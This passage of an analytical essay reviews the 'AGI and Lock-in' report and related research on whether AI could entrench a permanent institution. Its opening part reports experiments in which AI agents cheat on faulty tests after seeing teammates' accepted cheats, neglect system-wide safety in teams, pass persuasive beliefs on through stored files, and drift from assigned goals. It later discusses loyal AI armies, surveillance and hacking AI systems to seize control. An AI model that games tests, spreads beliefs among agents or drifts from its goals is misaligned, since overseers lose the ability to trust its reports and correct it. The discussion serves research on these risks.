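Contact between agents can make their errors even more alike. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating, and told them not to cheat. Only 7% cheated when working alone, but 94% did once a shared record showed them a teammate's cheat that an automatic check had accepted. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw the results cheated anyway. A supervisor that catches misconduct may therefore fail to contain it if other systems can see what happened.

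Resetting worked better. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. Among fresh agents that took over with only their predecessors' notes, 39% cheated. Warnings from honest teammates also helped, especially before the check had accepted a cheat. Vaid's agents had fixed weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so these results don't show a permanent change of goals. In Vaid's largest networks, all 3,055 agents obeyed the rule on the next problem.

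A team can also go wrong without anyone in it breaking a rule. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had a single agent and a team of nine each build a program for deciding which patients to treat for sepsis. No program could meet both the safety target and the budget. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the team's program scored 59 percentage points lower on catching sepsis than the single agent's, although every member ran the same model. Agents in teams checked the whole system less often and tended to treat problems outside their own task as someone else's. Mutual review did not reliably help, but a safety document from the manager combined with a safety lead who had authority over the whole project did. This result gives some support to the central interpreter that Finnveden and colleagues favour.

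An experiment by Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, comes closest to testing Dai's scenario of a persuasive argument. They evolved messages that persuade an agent to adopt a belief and pass it on. The beliefs could survive when an agent's working context was erased, because agents had written them into files that they read afterwards. A reset therefore has to erase stored memories too, along with any useful experience they contain. A short warning made agents almost immune, and the researchers call the danger "real but currently limited". Dai's scenario is harder to guard against, because nobody can warn against an argument that everyone believes is sound.

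Newer models have drifted less from their goals in direct tests. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) found that every model strayed somewhat from its assigned goal, though the best kept to it almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (fragments of text), according to a summary by the research programme MATS. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test, a simulation of stock trading, with later models. All but the oldest kept to their goal for 30 steps under pressure to abandon it. But when they took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted, many of them drifted too. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the tests.

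Such differences between models suggest that the failures depend on design and are not inevitable in AI. In Vaid's experiments, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. Finnveden and colleagues assume that engineers would understand their systems far better than these and would have spent heavily to select for stability, so drift in today's agents is weak evidence about whether better ones could avoid it. Good results are limited evidence too. Even if the 84 cases were independent, they would rule out only failure rates above about 3.5%. An institution meant to last a million years would need a rate many orders of magnitude lower, which behavioural tests alone could hardly establish. The institution would also have to read its systems' goals from their internal workings, which Finnveden and colleagues think would more likely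 than not become possible for builders willing to pay for it.

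## Whether such an institution could hold power, and whether one would arise

Finnveden and colleagues argue that if the engineers succeed and the institution's AI systems stay loyal, it could hold off everyone except aliens, provided it already has uncontested military and economic dominance. They say much less about how it would gain that dominance.

### Defending a dominant institution

A dictator today needs soldiers, police, tax collectors and power-station workers, and any of them can refuse to work for him. A dominant institution would give all these jobs to AI systems that share its goal. No general could then launch a coup, and a strike would achieve nothing because the institution would not need outsiders for weapons, energy or goods. People could harm it only by attacking it, and it could make enough loyal AI systems to outnumber anyone who tried. China already governs nearly a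 fifth of humanity, and Finnveden and colleagues see no fundamental barrier to governing the whole world, though it would take a great deal of administration.

In principle, the institution could replace the entire population with loyal AI, or assign an AI to watch each person at all times. "AGI and Lock-in" treats both as far more than stability requires. The institution would certainly have to stop others from building a rival army or weapons of mass destruction. It would also have to prevent unauthorised space travel, since settlers beyond its reach could build a civilisation that eventually threatened it. (This danger would probably disappear once the institution controlled all the space anyone could get to.)

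The institution might not need censorship, because people can hate a regime without being able to threaten it. It might still need to suppress any argument that could corrupt its own AI systems, like the one in Dai's hedonium example, though Finnveden and colleagues think this is unlikely. It might also have to ban AI more capable than its own, since a less capable monitor may not understand what such a system is doing.

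Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman worry less about natural disasters. A local disaster would not matter to an institution with copies of everything it needs in many places. For global disasters, they cite Ord's estimate of about a 1 in 10,000 chance this century of human extinction or a collapse without recovery. That risk would be too high over the periods they have in mind, since at a constant rate it leaves only a 37% chance of lasting a million years. But an AI civilisation would be sturdier than a human one. It would not catch diseases, and asteroids and volcanic eruptions threaten the whole planet mainly by filling the sky with dust, which kills plants and the animals that eat them. Machines running on nuclear power could wait until the sky cleared.

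Aliens are the exception because they might already be stronger when the two civilisations meet. A model that Finnveden and colleagues cite suggests that such a meeting is probably billions of years away, while the economist Robin Hanson expects one in roughly a billion years. On either estimate, an institution could last millions of years before then.

### The cost of watching everyone

Finnveden and colleagues argue that a full-time AI watcher for every person would take only a small fraction of a future economy's capacity. In 2022, eight of Nvidia's A100 chips, which together probably did at least as much computing as a human brain, cost about $10 an hour to rent. The paper does not give a total for the world's population, but at that price, running 8 billion watchers around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times the world's output in 2022. There were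 also only enough chips for a few million watchers.

The price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 each decade. After ten years of such declines, the watchers would cost about $117 trillion at the slowest rate, still more than the world produced in 2022, or $2.3 trillion at the fastest. The price would have to fall about 700-fold for them to cost 1% of 2022 output, which would take 11 to 37 years at these rates.

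These estimates are rough. Today's chips are approaching physical limits, and an order for billions of watchers would push prices up long before factories could meet the demand. But AGI could also make the world far richer and speed up the search for cheaper computing. The claim in "AGI and Lock-in" is plausible for a world that has had AGI for some time, but not for the first few years after AGI if prices and output follow past trends. An institution that wanted to act sooner could use fewer watchers. One per thousand people would have cost about $700 billion a year even at 2022 prices, and the institution could assign them mainly to the few people able to build dangerous weapons.

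"AGI and Lock-in" treats cybersecurity as the main uncertainty about how much control an institution would need. It suggests that some hacks might cause worldwide damage where power is highly centralised but not where it is spread out. This is a serious gap in the argument. Backup sites protect against earthquakes because an earthquake strikes one place, but a software flaw exists wherever the software runs. An attacker who found such a flaw could disable the loyal AI systems everywhere at once, or take control of them, which would bring back defection in a new form. Running several different kinds of AI would help, but the institution would then have to align and test each of them.

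### Evolution and decay

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller doubts that any regime could be permanent while its subjects keep reproducing. Over thousands of generations, he argues, natural selection would favour people who were better at resisting or evading the regime. He thinks an AI ruler whose goals never changed would be too rigid to keep up with them, but if it adapted, its goals would shift too and the regime would not be permanent. Miller was responding to MacAskill's book when it was new, probably before "AGI and Lock-in" came out.

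Finnveden and colleagues do not mention Miller, but their argument suggests an answer. Evolution needs variation, which in living things comes partly from errors in copying genes. Digital error correction could make copying errors in an AGI extremely rare. Humans would keep evolving, but even a cleverer or more defiant population would have no weapons. Miller's dilemma also assumes that a ruler cannot change its methods without changing its goals, but a cheetah that learns a new way of hunting still wants to eat gazelles. An AGI's goals might change if it learned so much, but that is the problem of drift again, so Miller's objection adds little for anyone who thinks that problem is solvable. The objection is much stronger against a human dynasty, whose rulers would also evolve.

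In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill suggests that a dictator with AGI could design later generations to endorse the regime, and would then have no reason to watch them.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), which Finnveden and colleagues cite, Hanson argues that immortality does not guarantee stable values or a takeover. Bacteria were until recently thought immortal, yet they compete all the time. Firms, cities and nations can outlive their members, but their values often change greatly. Software does not age, but "it consistently rots". Hanson thinks MacAskill's fears depend on one AI very rapidly becoming more capable than all of humanity, which he considers unlikely.

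Much of this does not apply to "AGI and Lock-in", which does not rely on immortality alone. Firms and cities change partly because new people keep joining them, whereas the institution it describes could keep restoring the same minds. Its argument also does not require a sudden leap in AI, because it assumes that most of the world's powers agree to set up the institution. Hanson can reasonably reply that the paper takes for granted the hard part, which is getting them to agree.

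The objection about rot is harder to answer. In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson explains that programmers keep altering large programs to suit new hardware and customers. These changes tie together parts that used to be separate, so each further change takes more work, until someone replaces the program with a new one. He sees similar patterns in legal codes, empires and old firms. His evidence on firms is mixed, since older firms grow more slowly but are no more likely to disappear in a given year. He ends by asking whether global governance would decay like these systems or renew itself like a competitive industry, and whether keeping it simple and modular would be enough to prevent decay.

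An institution willing to stagnate could avoid some of this rot by leaving its software alone. It could also restore the original version, though that version might suit a changed world badly. More importantly, decay usually ends a firm or a program because something better replaces it, and a dominant institution would forbid replacements. It might then become steadily worse at everything except staying in power, which could be worse than collapse for the people living under it. But if the rot reached the systems that guard and repair everything else, the institution would eventually fall even without a rival.

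Hanson later moved closer to the concern in "AGI and Lock-in". In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he writes that a world government of any existing kind probably would not last long, because such governments become less competent and accountable as they grow. He worries more about futarchy, his own proposal for a system in which people choose goals and betting markets are used to pick the policies most likely to achieve them. A world futarchy with the goals of preserving itself and keeping its residents happy might be very good at preventing rivals while humanity shrank comfortably towards extinction. If better decision-making could make a world government last, AGI might well make one last too.

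### How dominance might come about

All these defences are available only to an institution that is already dominant. Someone who expects the world to remain divided among several great powers could accept everything "AGI and Lock-in" says about surveillance and loyal armies, and still expect those powers to go on disrupting each other. Finnveden and colleagues' argument requires only that a world government be feasible. They add that the absence of one so far is weak evidence about the future, because the technology to run one has not existed for long.

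"AGI and Lock-in" gives some reasons why people might want a lasting institution. Some past dictators seem to have wanted lasting influence, but the motive need not be sinister. Libertarians might want permanent limits on interference with individual freedom. Many groups might agree that nobody should ever use a weapon capable of destroying civilisation. Even people with no fixed view of the future might want to guarantee good conditions for deciding on one later.

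If AGI made everyone extremely rich, stability would become more attractive, because most people would lose little by spending part of their wealth on a durable political order. A group that always wanted more resources would also care about stability, because most of the resources it could hope to use are in space, and it would want to be sure that they went to the right purpose for a very long time.

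Finnveden and colleagues think disagreement between powerful groups is a much bigger obstacle than cost, but AGI might help with this too, by solving commitment problems. Two rival states may both prefer a compromise to a war, yet refuse it because neither trusts the other to keep its word once the balance of power shifts. If they could jointly build AI systems with the goal of upholding the compromise, and give those systems enough military power to enforce it, neither would have to trust the other. The Forethought essay adds that each side must be able to verify that all the military and police AI in both countries is loyal to the treaty. Until it can, handing over weapons would be risky, and a state that expected to win the race for AGI might prefer to wait.

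Fear of rapid change could also push people towards lock-in. AGI could think much faster than humans, and if wars and shifts of power sped up in proportion, people might live through a century's worth of political upheaval in a few years. Leaders who only wanted to survive and keep their positions into old age would have to make society far more stable than it is now. They might, for example, enforce treaties centrally or constantly vet the AI systems that run the government. Once they had achieved this stability, making it last much longer might take little extra effort.

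A government could build a million-year institution in stages, making itself secure for a few decades and using that time to extend its security to a few centuries. MacAskill calls the point at which this process sustains itself "lock-in escape velocity". In his example, leaders who are secure for 10 years use them to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. At that rate, reaching a million years would take only 17 stages, and a government with a 95% chance of completing each stage would have about a 42% chance of completing them all. A regime that faced a risky succession every 16 years would have to survive more than 60,000 successions to last as long.

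Such a government would be most vulnerable in its first decade, when it would still depend on human soldiers and officials and would probably still have foreign rivals. Everything that ended past regimes could end it too. Gradual entrenchment makes lock-in easier to start, but the government would still have to win and hold power by ordinary means first.

A more general argument is that if the world has some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. At 0.1% a year, the chance is 63% within a thousand years and over 99.99% within ten thousand. The yearly chance might not stay fixed, but Finnveden and colleagues reply that if stable states which now seem possible became permanently very unlikely, that would suggest that something had stabilised. This is a good reason to expect some features of society to settle eventually, but not a reason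 to expect any particular feature to settle or one institution to control those that do.

MacAskill goes further than "AGI and Lock-in" by arguing that one country or alliance is "reasonably likely" to become far more powerful than the rest in the decades after AGI. If AI greatly accelerates its own improvement, he expects even a small lead to become decisive. He also thinks lock-in could happen without a dominant power. A single country could entrench its own constitution, and its values would last if it kept a stable share of world power. If star systems turn out to be much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles one first could hold it indefinitely. This weakens the objection that lock-in depends on a world government, although it relies on a guess about military technology that nobody can yet test.

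### How likely it is

Published estimates mostly concern totalitarianism, which is only one thing an institution might lock in. The oldest is Caplan's estimate of a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last at least another thousand. When he repeated the figure on Econlib in August 2008, he said he had never lost a night's sleep over it, and warned that overblown fears of catastrophe could become the excuse for a world government and so lead to something worse.

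Caplan's estimate depends heavily on dominance. His 5% drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall over the next thousand years, and rises to 25%, which is 250 times the 0.1% figure, if the number falls to one. These figures are consistent only if he gives the world at most a 20% chance of becoming a single country.

Stephen Clare made a separate estimate for roughly the next century in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, an article for 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good. He gives a 25% chance that technology makes permanent entrenchment possible, a 25% chance that someone then tries it, and a 5% chance that the attempt succeeds, for a combined chance of about 0.3%. In *Why Orwell would hate AI* (2024), the newsletter that announced the article, he had put the risk at "much less than 1%".

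An earlier version of Clare's article gave a figure of about 1 in 30,000, roughly a hundredth of the current one. Clare multiplied a 10% chance that AI gives somebody a decisive edge, a 3% chance that a totalitarian state is the one to get it, and a 1% chance that this state then entrenches itself forever. 80,000 Hours says it updated the article in response to feedback. Such a large change is a good reason not to take either figure very seriously, and Clare himself says he is very uncertain about the inputs.

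If the risk stayed constant, the current figure of 0.3% a century would add up to about 3% over a thousand years, the period Caplan's figure covers, so the two are closer than they look. But Caplan counts only a world government that lasts a thousand years, while Clare also discusses the permanent loss of a single large country and has in mind a regime that lasts indefinitely.

David Althaus, who has written about the risks from malevolent leaders, agreed that a totalitarian regime is very unlikely to control most of humanity's future. But he thought Clare's original 1 in 30,000 was too low for a related outcome, in which a totalitarian or fanatical regime permanently controls a significant part of that future and causes enormous suffering there. He thought the chance of that might be more than 1%. Clare's estimate is low partly because he expects other countries to resist. Althaus replied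 that autocracies often help each other, as Germany, Italy and Japan did in the Second World War. By his rough guess, autocracies produce 20 to 25% of world output today, and a group that size might survive without ever dominating anyone else.

Lock-in as Finnveden and colleagues define it would include a lasting democracy or a permanent ban on certain weapons, so none of these figures is its probability. MacAskill comes closest to estimating this broader probability. He expects the variance in the future's possible value to shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI taking control from humans. His estimate is a judgement rather than the output of a model, and it concerns how much events this century will settle, for good or ill.

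His essay is also the clearest case of later work building on "AGI and Lock-in". He adopts the report's definition of lock-in as the best he knows and summarises its case for AGI-based institutions, then adds other routes to lock-in. 80,000 Hours calls the report the most extensive discussion it has seen of whether a ruler could entrench long-term control with AI. This influence is within a small circle, since MacAskill asked for the report and co-founded 80,000 Hours.
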